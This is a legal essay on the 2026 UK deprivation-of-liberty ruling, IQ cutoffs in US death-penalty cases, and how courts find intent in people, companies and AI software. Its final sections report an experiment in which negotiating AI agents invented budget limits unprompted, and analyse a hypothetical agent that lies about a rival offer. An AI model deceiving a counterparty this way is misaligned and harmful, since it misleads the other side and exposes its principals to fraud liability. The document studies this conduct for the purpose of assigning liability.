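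Applying this approach to the people in the 2014 case, the justices concluded that neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of liberty, because both were happy where they lived and their homes were as normal as possible. They reserved their opinion on P but noted some features that pointed against a deprivation. In 2014 even the dissenters had agreed that P was deprived of his liberty.

### Consent without capacity

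The ruling on consent may matter more than the list of factors. English law normally requires a person who consents to treatment to understand and weigh the relevant information. The court held that, for Article 5, it is enough that people are aware of their living arrangements and can know and communicate whether they are happy with them. A woman with dementia who could not compare two care homes may still be able to say that she likes the one she lives in.

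This consent helps determine whether a deprivation of liberty has happened at all, whereas consent to an operation permits someone to override a right. A resident who consents can therefore remove the legal checks without knowing that they exist.

The court said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about a person's attitude, and that apparent acceptance counts for less if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. But two passages are hard to reconcile when a resident is quiet and a care worker has to decide whether he is content or resigned. *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16*, Hilder's (2026) note to fellow Court of Protection judges issued on the day of the ruling, quotes the court's warning that "mere compliance or acquiescence" is not enough. Kelly and colleagues quote another paragraph, under which residents of a secure home can be taken to have tacitly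 consented if they understand the situation and have a realistic chance to object but do not object.

People who cannot form a wish to leave fall outside Article 5 for another reason. The court endorsed an earlier ruling about a girl of 12 who had profound disabilities and responded like a baby of a few months. Her carers watched her constantly, but she could neither leave nor want to, so they were not preventing her from doing anything. The court agreed with Lady Hale that liberty means the same for everyone, but she had taken this to mean that disabled people must get the same protection against confinement. The court concluded instead that nobody can take away a freedom that a person's condition has already made impossible.

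### Respect or loss of protection

Supporters of the ruling can argue that it takes disabled people's views seriously. Under the acid test, MIG's happiness in her home had no bearing on whether the state was detaining her. The court thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's views because some people struggle to express theirs, and it worried about intrusive assessments of people who had no complaint. Walker reports that some social workers had also felt the test subjected suitable arrangements to too much scrutiny. Lorraine Currie, a mental capacity consultant whose article appears in Open Justice Court of Protection's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*, welcomed the judgment as a return to common sense.

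The court added that people in care have other protections, including independent reviews and audits, and the right to have their views considered. It accepted that regular checks are valuable, but did not accept that their value justified stretching the definition of detention.

Oliver Lewis, the barrister who represented the charities, told Walker that staff may misread people who communicate without speech, and that others may seem to consent because they are under pressure, live in an institution with a closed culture, or fear the carers they depend on. The court acknowledged much of this. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces paragraphs in which the court said that carers can misuse sedatives and restraints even in a person's own home, and that it did not underestimate how hard it is to tell agreement from objection.

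Critics are partly concerned about who makes the first judgement. The staff of the home or hospital usually start an application. Under the acid test, they had to notice facts about the placement, such as whether they supervised the person constantly. Now they must also interpret the person's feelings about the care they provide, and if they conclude that the person is happy, no independent assessor may ever check. This seems the strongest objection to the ruling, because outside checks matter most where staff are bad at noticing unhappiness or have a reason to overlook it.

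Mark Stephens, co-chair of the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, thinks the judgment may be legally correct but expects overstretched services to apply it inconsistently. Kaplow's economics of rules and standards supports that worry, since a question that comes up hundreds of thousands of times a year is normally a good candidate for a rule. But Kaplow compares the costs of deciding cases, and the acid test was cheap to apply. The expense came from what had to happen after each finding that someone was deprived of liberty.

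### The first decisions under the new standard

The court allowed no transition period, so every care home and hospital had to change its approach at once. Early rulings suggest that a person's objections will carry the most weight. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) describes the case of a woman who was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". The judge, Hilder, called her case the "very exemplar" of why the state has to provide safeguards. *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports that another resident's protests against a curfew were "compelling" evidence of a deprivation. The observer who reported that hearing still had questions about how judges reach these decisions.

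These were comparatively easy cases, because the people concerned clearly objected. Hospitals waited longer for guidance from the courts. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reported the first detailed ruling on medical treatment in late November, almost six months after the law changed.

### A bad criterion or too little money

The acid test may have failed because it covered people it should not have, or because nobody paid for the safeguards it required. According to the Supreme Court, the test covered more than Article 5 prohibits. More assessors would not have corrected that error, but would only have authorised MIG's detention sooner, although on the 2026 reading MIG was not detained.

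The delays have more to do with money and procedure. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* cites a Law Commission estimate that full compliance would have cost about £2.2 billion a year. The judges who widened the entitlement in 2014 had no power to fund it. Ministers promised a replacement scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019 and consulted on it in 2022. Bond Solon's *Cheshire West Reversal* notes that they never brought it in. The government then asked the court to narrow the definition, a change that reduces the cost without a new scheme.

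Assessors can approve a placement and still improve it by attaching conditions, so the 97.5% approval rate alone cannot show how many assessments left people better off and how many were unnecessary. Care Inspectorate Wales' *DoLS Annual Monitoring Report 2024-25* (2026) found that some regions used conditions more than others, and said officials should use them to reduce or remove restrictions.

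After the acid test, many more vulnerable people got the independent checks its makers wanted for them. In 2024–25 English assessors completed 159,665 full assessments, about twelve times the number of *applications* in the year before the ruling. The test still fell far short of its promise, and people in urgent need may have waited behind others who were content, but it would be too harsh to say that it backfired.

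The Care Home Environment's *Deprivation of liberty ruling will cut authorisations 'significantly', say ministers* reports that the government expects far fewer authorisations but wants staff to refer borderline cases for review. The reduction should free assessors to focus on people who object. BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* says another consultation on the Liberty Protection Safeguards is expected in 2026. If the new scheme keeps the Article 5 definition, contented residents like MIG will remain outside it however well the government funds it.

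## IQ scores and intellectual disability in US death-penalty law

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from executing people with intellectual disability, by six votes to three. Until then, a jury could hear about a defendant's disability and still choose a death sentence. Daryl Atkins, who had robbed and shot an airman, argued that juries were bad at identifying the defendants who did not deserve to die. The court replaced their case-by-case judgement with a ban on executing anyone in the group.

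In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court majority repeated the reasons for the ban on executing people with intellectual disability. These people find it harder to reason, learn from experience and control their impulses, so they are less to blame for their actions, and the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. They are also at greater risk of wrongful execution, because they are more likely to confess falsely and less able to help their lawyers.

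The ban requires a way to tell who is intellectually disabled, and the court left the states to develop one. Experts can disagree widely about who qualifies. Justice Clarence Thomas recalled in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) that at Atkins's own trial, one psychologist put Atkins's IQ at 59 and another thought he was of at least average intelligence.

### From a definition to a cutoff

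Clinicians define intellectual disability by three conditions, and a person has to meet all of them:

- intellectual functioning far below average
- weak adaptive skills, which means difficulty in learning basic skills and adjusting to changing circumstances
- the appearance of these problems during the developmental years, which Florida and Alabama end at 18.

The first condition can be expressed as an IQ score. The average score is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 15 points. "Far below average" usually means at least two standard deviations below the mean, a score of roughly 70 or below. Between 2% and 3% of people score that low.

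Florida's legislature adopted this definition in 2001. Its staff noted that the bill set no fixed IQ level and that the figure of 70 could extend to 75, but in 2007 the state's supreme court read the law as a strict cutoff. Under that reading, a prisoner without a score of 70 or below did not count as disabled, and judges could not consider any other evidence that he was. In the terms Bernat, Culver and Gert used for death, Florida had turned a test result into a criterion.

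The cutoff decided the case of Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for a murder in 1978. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as disabled, and a sentencing judge had found substantial evidence that he had been disabled all his life. His nine IQ scores over 40 years ranged from 60 to 80. The court excluded the two below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left 71 as the lowest and ended the inquiry.

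In Hall v. Florida (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's IQ cutoff by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number". Florida had treated an IQ score as conclusive, although clinicians would consider other evidence, and had ignored the score's imprecision. A prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must now be allowed to present other evidence, such as evidence about adaptive skills. The ruling did not abolish numerical limits. Some states used a cutoff of 75 or higher, which Hall, the prisoner in the case, did not challenge.

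### The margin of error

If somebody could take the same IQ test many times without learning from it, the scores would still vary, because poor health, the examiner's manner or a lucky guess can change the result. Psychologists call the average of these hypothetical scores the person's "true" score. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) describes how far single scores typically fall from it. About 68% of scores land within one SEM of the true score and about 95% within two, so with an SEM of 2.5, a score of 71 has a 95% range of 66 to 76.

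The standard error of measurement (SEM) describes the reliability of an IQ score, not its validity. Validity here means how well IQ tracks the impairments in reasoning and self-control that led the Court in *Atkins* to bar the execution of people with intellectual disability.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hall*, objected that the majority's approach conflicts with the burden of proof. A state may require a prisoner to prove that he is *more likely than not* to be disabled. Suppose he scores 72 on a test with an SEM of 2. By Alito's calculation, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is only about 17%, yet he could present further evidence. This objection is not decisive, because the prisoner must still prove that he is disabled. Alito's complaint that the majority never settled how wide the margin of error should be is stronger.

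### Texas's seven factors

Florida relied too heavily on IQ scores, while the highest criminal court in Texas distrusted clinicians' standards for adaptive behaviour. In 2004 it called those standards "exceedingly subjective" and listed seven questions for judges to consider, including whether the person's family, friends and teachers thought he was disabled, whether he could lie effectively in his own interest, and whether the crime required planning. The court cited no medical or legal authority for these questions. It wanted to identify the people whom Texans would agree to exempt from the death penalty, and suggested that most Texans might exempt Lennie, the farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*.

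The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned Bobby James Moore, who had shot a shop assistant during a robbery when he was 20. At 13 he had not understood the days of the week, or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. The Texas court cited as evidence against disability that he had lived on the streets, mowed lawns and played pool for money. The Supreme Court majority ruled that the seven factors Texas used were based on lay stereotypes, since people with mild disability may do all of these things. It also noted that Texas did not use the factors outside death-penalty cases. In a second ruling in 2019, the Court noted that the three dissenters had agreed that the factors were unacceptable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court itself concluded in that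 ruling that Moore was disabled.

The courts also disagreed about Moore's IQ scores. The judge who first heard his claim accepted six scores, which averaged 70.66. The Texas appeal court rejected most of them as unreliable and kept only a 78 and a 74, which raised his average by more than five points, to 76. With the test's margin of error, the 74 represented a range from 69 to 79, but the court disregarded the lower part of that range, partly because Moore had seemed depressed when he took the test. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such circumstances cannot narrow a test's margin of error.

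### Joseph Smith's five scores

Joseph Smith beat a man to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. The state's definition of intellectual disability requires him to prove an IQ of 70 or below, along with the other two conditions. The opinions in *Hamm v. Smith* give five scores, all above 70: 75 and 74 at school, 72 in 1998, and 78 and 74 on tests for a later federal hearing.

Smith's lowest score was 72, on a 1998 test with a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 3. One SEM either side of 72 gives a range of 69 to 75, and two SEMs give 66 to 78. On this score alone, Smith's true IQ could well be 70 or below.

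Smith's five scores average 74.6. An average is usually more precise than a single score because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the SEM of the average is the SEM of one test divided by the square root of the number of tests. Assuming an SEM of 3 for each test (the ranges the experts gave for the last two imply slightly smaller errors), the SEM of the average is 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3, and the 95% range is 71.9 to 77.3. The whole range is above 70, so Smith fails the first condition.

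If we calculate as Alito did in *Hall*, the chance that Smith's true IQ is 70 or below is about one in four based on the score of 72, but about one in 3,000 based on the average of his scores.

That last figure is falsely precise because it assumes that the tests' errors are independent. The majority in *Hall* warned that a flawed test, or one that examiners repeatedly give in a flawed way, can produce similar wrong scores each time. Averaging does not remove an error that all the scores share. If half of the error variance (the square of the SEM) is common to Smith's five tests, the SEM of the average rises to about 2.3 and the 95% range runs from 70 to 79, which just reaches the cutoff.

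Outdated norms are one source of shared error. Average performance on IQ tests in the United States rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the *Flynn effect*. Publishers periodically reset the average to 100, but someone who takes an old test is compared with an earlier group that performed worse, so the score comes out too high. If, hypothetically, each of Smith's tests had been 15 years out of date, the correction would lower his average from 74.6 to about 70. Taking more tests with equally old norms would make the inflated average look more certain without correcting it.

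### The dismissal of *Hamm v. Smith*

In 2021 a federal judge, Callie Granade, found Smith's IQ scores inconclusive and considered other evidence. His school had classified him as disabled in seventh grade, and as an adult he had struggled to live independently. But he had scored at an 11th-grade level (about age 16 or 17) on a reading test, which the state's expert thought inconsistent with disability. Granade called it a close case and concluded that he was disabled.

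An appeal court upheld her decision in 2023, in an opinion that seemed to rely only on the score of 69. The justices asked the appeal court to clarify, and it replied that it had considered the evidence as a whole. They then agreed to decide how courts should treat several scores together. Howe reports in *Court to consider the role of IQ tests in ban on executing* that the Trump administration supported Alabama, arguing that several IQ tests, like several election polls, give a more accurate picture than one. The comparison also illustrates the weakness of averaging, since polls that all miss the same voters will be wrong in the same direction.

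On 21 May 2026, the court dismissed the case 5–4 without answering the question, so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, reports that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained in a concurring opinion why the case was unsuitable. The parties agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula, and none of the experts at Smith's hearing, including Alabama's, had combined his scores by any of the methods the state later proposed. The justices would have had to choose between statistical methods that no lower court had examined.

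Thomas dissented and wanted to overrule *Atkins*, because he thinks the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments concerns methods of punishment and not who receives them. Alito also dissented, arguing that lower courts needed guidance, and Thomas, Chief Justice John Roberts and Neil Gorsuch joined most of his opinion. To argue against relying on the lowest score, Alito described a hypothetical defendant who scores 71 on one of 12 tests and between the 80s and 100 on the rest. Under a lowest-score rule, no court could reject this defendant's claim on the scores alone. This is a convincing argument against the rule, though Smith's scores are much closer together.

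Alito listed three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median (74 for Smith) and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He called the composite mathematically rigorous. It measures how unusual a person's combined results are. People who do badly on one test often do somewhat better on the next, so doing badly on all five is rarer than doing badly on one. The composite is therefore further below 100 than the average, which makes it more favourable to Smith.

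The size of this effect depends on how closely the tests correlate. Smith's scores fall short of 100 by 127 points in total. His composite score is 100 − 127/√(5 + 20*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two of the tests. With a correlation of 0.8, the composite is 72.3. The table compares the methods, using an SEM of 3 for each test and a range of two SEMs either side of the estimate. The correlations and the share of common error are illustrative.

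| Method | Estimate | 95% range | Does the range include 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score only | 72 | 66 to 78 | Yes |
| Average, independent errors | 74.6 | 71.9 to 77.3 | No |
| Average, half of error variance shared | 74.6 | 70.0 to 79.2 | Just |
| Composite, correlation of 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 | Yes |
| Composite, correlation of 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.7 to 76.3 | No |

Under Alito's approach, a court may reject a claim on the composite score alone only if the score's whole range is above 70. A modest change in the assumed correlation could therefore determine whether Alabama may execute Smith.

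### The case for a number

The best argument for a numerical IQ rule is equal treatment. Two prisoners with the same scores should get the same answer, whichever judge hears the case and whichever experts they can afford. Alito warned in *Hamm* that without clear IQ rules, these hearings become "battles of experts". The lower courts had admitted that Smith's case largely came down to which expert the judge believed. Alito also thinks evidence about adaptive skills has little to do with blame. Granade had considered whether Smith kept a bank account and could shop for groceries, and neither has much bearing on his responsibility for a murder.

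Relying on IQ scores leaves experts less room to argue over a prisoner's daily life, but they can still dispute the scores. In both Hall's case and Moore's, the result depended on which scores the court left out. The result can also depend on the confidence level used to set the margin of error. Smith's last score of 74 had a 95% range of 70 to 79 but a 90% range of 71 to 78, so a lawyer could exclude 70 by arguing for the 90% range. Sotomayor pointed out that one of Alito's three methods is itself an expert's judgement.

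Kaplow's cost argument gives little support to a strict rule here, because courts rarely face the question. Smith's lawyers found only 43 cases since 2014 in which courts had evaluated several IQ scores, though Alito counted 56. Courts have the resources to examine so few people individually, and they have strong reason to do so because a mistaken execution cannot be undone.

*Hamm v. Smith Explained*, by The Arc, a disability organisation that filed a brief in the case, argues that IQ tests cannot replace a full clinical assessment. This is right for scores near the cutoff, but a score should be able to decide clearer cases. A prisoner who repeatedly scores around 100 on sound tests does not need a hearing on his everyday skills. Under the approach in *Hall*, the score can settle clear cases, while courts look at other evidence in borderline ones. Even a fixed cutoff of 75 would wrongly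 exclude fewer disabled people from protection than one of 70.

Alito's more serious criticism concerns those borderline cases. The definition requires both low intellectual functioning and weak adaptive skills, but Granade relied partly on Smith's adaptive problems to decide that his intellectual functioning was low. If courts do this routinely, the first condition will add little to the second in such cases. Clinicians reply that the two are related and have to be assessed together. A court can do that and still explain separately why the prisoner meets each condition.

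States may still choose how to combine IQ scores, provided they allow for measurement error. Sotomayor found no state legislature or appeal court that had required courts to combine them. Any state that wants to do so would be wise to choose the formula, the confidence level and the correction for old norms before it knows which prisoners they will favour.

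## Intent: how courts find it in people, companies and software

The same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on what the person who caused it wanted, knew or ignored. Criminal law sorts these mental states into grades, and a jury decides which grade the evidence supports, so courts can judge intent without a settled theory of what intention is.

### Four grades of fault

Older criminal statutes used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, offered four terms to replace them in its *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. New Hampshire is one of the states that adopted all four, in a statute headed *General Requirements of Culpability*. A plane crash can illustrate each of them:

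- *Purposely*: causing the result is the person's "conscious object". A man puts a bomb on a plane because he wants to kill his wife, who is on board.
- *Knowingly*: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. The bomber has nothing against the other passengers, but he knows that they will die too.
- *Recklessly*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A mechanic notices a crack in an engine part and clears the plane to fly because he wants to go home.
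- *Negligently*: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not. A mechanic skips the inspection and never learns about the crack.

For recklessness and negligence, the behaviour must also fall grossly short of what the law expects of a person in that situation. If a statute does not name a grade, the prosecution has to prove at least recklessness.

The code uses words like "conscious" and "aware" without defining them, so jurors rely on their ordinary understanding. Negligence requires no particular mental state. Courts judge it by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, so it is the easiest grade of fault to extend to things that may not have minds.

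In English law, by contrast, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death or serious injury he did not aim to cause, but only if that result was virtually certain and he realised this. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict Woollin of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Under this rule, the House of Lords quashed the murder conviction in *R v Woollin* (1998) and substituted manslaughter. Legum's *R v. Woollin [1999] AC 82* quotes Lord Steyn's objection that the phrase "substantial risk" had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness".

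Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a form of intention or merely strong evidence of it. *Woollin*, a commentary on the case, discusses a 1985 example in which a man boards a plane only to escape his pursuers, knowing that it is going to Manchester. He intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. Lord Steyn observed that the test had caused no practical difficulties in twelve years, so trial courts had evidently managed without settling the disagreement.

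### Inferring a mental state from conduct

A jury infers intent from what the defendant did, said and must have known, because it cannot test for intent directly as a doctor tests for a reflex. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) notes that courts treat persistence as a sign of purpose. Someone who meets an obstacle and tries another way to reach the same result probably wants that result.

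Conduct can also suggest innocence. Joe Morissette, who collected scrap metal, took spent bomb casings from a US Air Force practice range in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that taking them was enough to presume criminal intent. In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, because jurors who considered how openly he had acted might have believed him.

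### Two outward tests that failed

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), English judges tried the simpler approach of ignoring the defendant's mind and asking what anyone would have expected to happen. Jim Smith was driving through London with stolen goods in his car when a police officer told him to pull over. He accelerated with the officer clinging to the car, and the officer fell into the path of another vehicle and died. Smith said he had not meant to hurt him. The House of Lords held that Smith was guilty of murder if an ordinary, responsible person would have foreseen serious injury as the natural and probable result, even if Smith himself had not.

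Australia's highest court refused to follow the decision, and the British Parliament reversed it in 1967. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act, jurors do not have to infer that a defendant intended or foresaw a result just because it was natural and probable. They must decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually intended or foresaw.

In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a trial judge's instruction to jurors that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but argued that a personality disorder and alcohol had prevented him from doing so purposely or knowingly. Some jurors might have thought the instruction meant they had to find intent, and others that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either way, the prosecution would no longer have had to prove intent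 beyond reasonable doubt.

The natural consequences of an act are good evidence of what someone intended, but both tests treated that evidence as conclusive. Florida made a similar mistake when it used an IQ score alone to decide whether a prisoner was disabled. The outward test did not distinguish people who mean to cause harm from people who fail to foresee harm that almost anyone else would foresee, perhaps because they are drunk, panicking or slow to understand. In the Model Penal Code's terms, *Smith* allowed a court to punish negligence as murder, when murdering a police officer carried the death penalty.

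The outward test had advantages. It did not rely on defendants to tell the truth about what they foresaw, and two juries are more likely to agree on what a reasonable person would have foreseen than on what a particular defendant foresaw. But prosecutors lost little when the test was dropped, because jurors may still infer that a defendant foresaw the obvious, and they usually will.

Contract law has long used an outward test with much less trouble. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Gervais and Nay discuss, a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. The buyer had relied on what he could see, and the seller lost his farm but was not convicted of a crime. An outward test therefore works better in law that protects people who rely on appearances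 than in law that assigns blame.

### How a company can intend something

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat the mental state of one or more people as the company's. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction. The difficulty is deciding whose mental state to use.

English courts traditionally looked for a company's intent only in its most senior officers, its "directing mind and will". In 1971 the House of Lords considered a Tesco branch that had charged more for washing powder than its posters advertised, because the manager had not checked the shelves. The judges held that a branch manager was too junior to be Tesco's directing mind, so he was "another person" whom Tesco could blame to avoid conviction. This *senior-officer doctrine* made large companies harder to convict than small ones, since the owner of a small firm often commits the offence personally. After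 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and 193 people died, a manslaughter case against the operator collapsed because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough was guilty.

American federal courts go much further. Since a 1909 case about a railway that gave illegal rebates to sugar shippers, they have held a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Under this rule, *employer liability* (lawyers call it *respondeat superior*), it is hard for a large company to escape responsibility, but courts can also convict a company whose employee broke its express instructions.

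Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The Bank of New England failed to report a customer who withdrew more than $10,000 at a time by presenting several smaller cheques together. The judge told the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew, and in 1987 an appeal court approved this *collective knowledge* approach. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, quote the court's reason, that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge". The approach stops companies from protecting themselves by keeping employees ignorant of each other's work. But it is harder to combine employees' purposes than their knowledge. If one employee knows that some drums contain acid and another knows that the drums leak, the company may be said to know that acid is leaking, even though nobody there intended it to leak.

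Britain has recently widened its own rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation is guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a *senior manager* commits them while acting within their authority. The term covers anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, including people well below board level. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending the rule to all crimes. Since September 2025, large organisations have also been criminally liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud for the organisation's benefit, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the organisation itself intended the fraud.

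All these rules still assume that a human did or knew something. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this assumption fails when the software itself chooses the harmful act.

### Trading programs and their programmer

The leading case on the mental state behind a computer program involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2, which traded on it. B2C2 used a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program based its prices on other people's orders. In case there were too few orders, Boonen gave it a fallback selling price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 this was about 250 times the market rate.

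On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update its own trading program, which made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders, and the order book thinned out. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

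Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. A contract can be void if one side knew the other was mistaken about its terms. A court may also set a contract aside if one side should have known about the other's mistake and took unfair advantage of it. But no human at B2C2 knew that these trades were happening.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its behaviour followed from his choices. The court asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he wanted to exploit such a mistake. It also considered anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, because otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake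 and leave the program running to profit from it.

The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The appeal court accepted this, and said Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events to know about the customers' mistake. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

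Low and Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, had objected that nobody can expect a programmer to predict a mistake. The court replied that a programmer only has to contemplate the type of mistake, not its details. That answers the objection in principle, but it will still be hard to prove what type of mistake a programmer had in mind months earlier.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court split four to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. The majority rejected a similar argument from Quoine as artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without giving anyone a last look at the terms.

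The majority's approach works for a program that can only do what its programmer specified. It is much less suitable for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps without a person approving each one. An agent built on a large language model may respond differently when given the same instruction twice, and nobody has written its responses in advance. Its developer may never have considered the sentence that caused the harm.

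### Three proposals for AI

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take the view that current AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. They propose two ways to stop this from protecting the people who use such systems from liability. First, where a law requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a law makes liability depend on a mental state, courts should instead ask whether those who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. They argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

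Ayres and Balkin's presumption closely resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom*. They justify it by asking why the law normally considers a person's actual state of mind. One reason is to protect liberty, because people who could go to prison for words they did not realise were threatening might keep quiet when they had something valuable to say. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

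This is a good argument for presuming an intention in the software, but it does not justify applying a lower standard to the people behind it. Letting prosecutors prove a crime of purpose by showing that a developer was unreasonable would repeat the error in *Smith*. The objection is weaker for defamation and copyright, the two applications that Ayres and Balkin work out, because both are mainly matters of civil law.

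Gervais and Nay think courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without claiming that it has a mind. They suggest weighing five factors:

- how far the system chose its own actions and methods
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour afterwards
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable the people in it are.

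Whether conduct counts as intentional can depend on the area of law. The same conduct might qualify in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial, where Gervais and Nay would look only for a guilty human.

The researchers ran two experiments to show that the factors describe real behaviour. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the setup introduced missing components, blocked permissions and other faults. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, two agents with opposing goals invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. An AI coding tool built, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so the results are better evidence that such behaviour occurs than of how common it is in business.

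Only some of these factors are evidence of purpose. A system is no more likely to have intended something because nobody can explain it or because it works in a hospital. Those factors are reasons to hold someone responsible, and Gervais and Nay want intent to serve that function in law. But they don't say how much weight each factor carries, so two judges could easily reach different results on the same facts.

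Mukherjee and Chang propose examining an AI system for evidence about the people who made and used it. Their framework, *operational agency*, uses three proxies. The goals built into a system are a proxy for human intent, and its ability to predict outcomes is a proxy for foresight, so a developer whose logs contained warnings of a harm cannot claim it was unforeseeable. The system's safeguards show whether the developer took reasonable care. A court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved and decide how much each link contributed to the harm. Nobody is at fault if the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound.

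A system's design works best as a proxy for intent when the software has one purpose. If a developer rewards a system for evading copyright protection, the design shows what the developer wanted. Design is much less informative about intent when thousands of companies use a general-purpose model for different tasks, since the relevant goal may come from a single line that one customer typed.

### An AI agent that lies in a negotiation

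Suppose a company tells an AI agent to buy a software licence as cheaply as possible. The agent tells the seller that a rival has offered the same product for $80,000. No rival has made such an offer, but the seller believes the agent and lowers its price from $120,000. Nobody at the buyer told the agent to lie or knew that it had. The seller later learns the truth and sues for fraud, which normally requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or made recklessly.

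If the court looked for a guilty programmer, as in *Quoine*, the seller would probably lose, because no human had this lie in mind.

Ayres and Balkin's two methods could produce different results. If the court presumes that the agent intended to mislead the seller, the buyer is liable as it would be for a dishonest employee. If the court asks whether the buyer acted reasonably, a buyer that tested the agent and prohibited it from making false statements might win.

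Gervais and Nay would probably hold the buyer liable, however careful it had been. The agent itself chose to lie in pursuit of its goal, and the buyer had presented it to the seller as its negotiator. They point out that misrepresentations an agent makes within the scope of its authority generally bind the principal.

Mukherjee and Chang would want to see the records. If the developer's tests had shown agents inventing rival offers, the developer would bear most of the fault, and a buyer who gave an innocent instruction would bear little. A buyer who told the agent to say whatever it took would bear much more.

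| Approach | Nobody foresaw the lie and safeguards were reasonable | The developer's tests had revealed the lying, but it added no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's knowledge, as in *Quoine* | No fraud | Fraud only if the developer or buyer meant to exploit the lies |
| Ayres and Balkin | Buyer liable under the presumption, but perhaps not under the reasonableness standard | Developer liable for careless design, and buyer liable under the presumption |
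| Gervais and Nay | Buyer liable to the seller, but no crime | Buyer liable to the seller, and possible criminal recklessness by anyone who knew the risk |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Nobody at fault | Developer mainly at fault |

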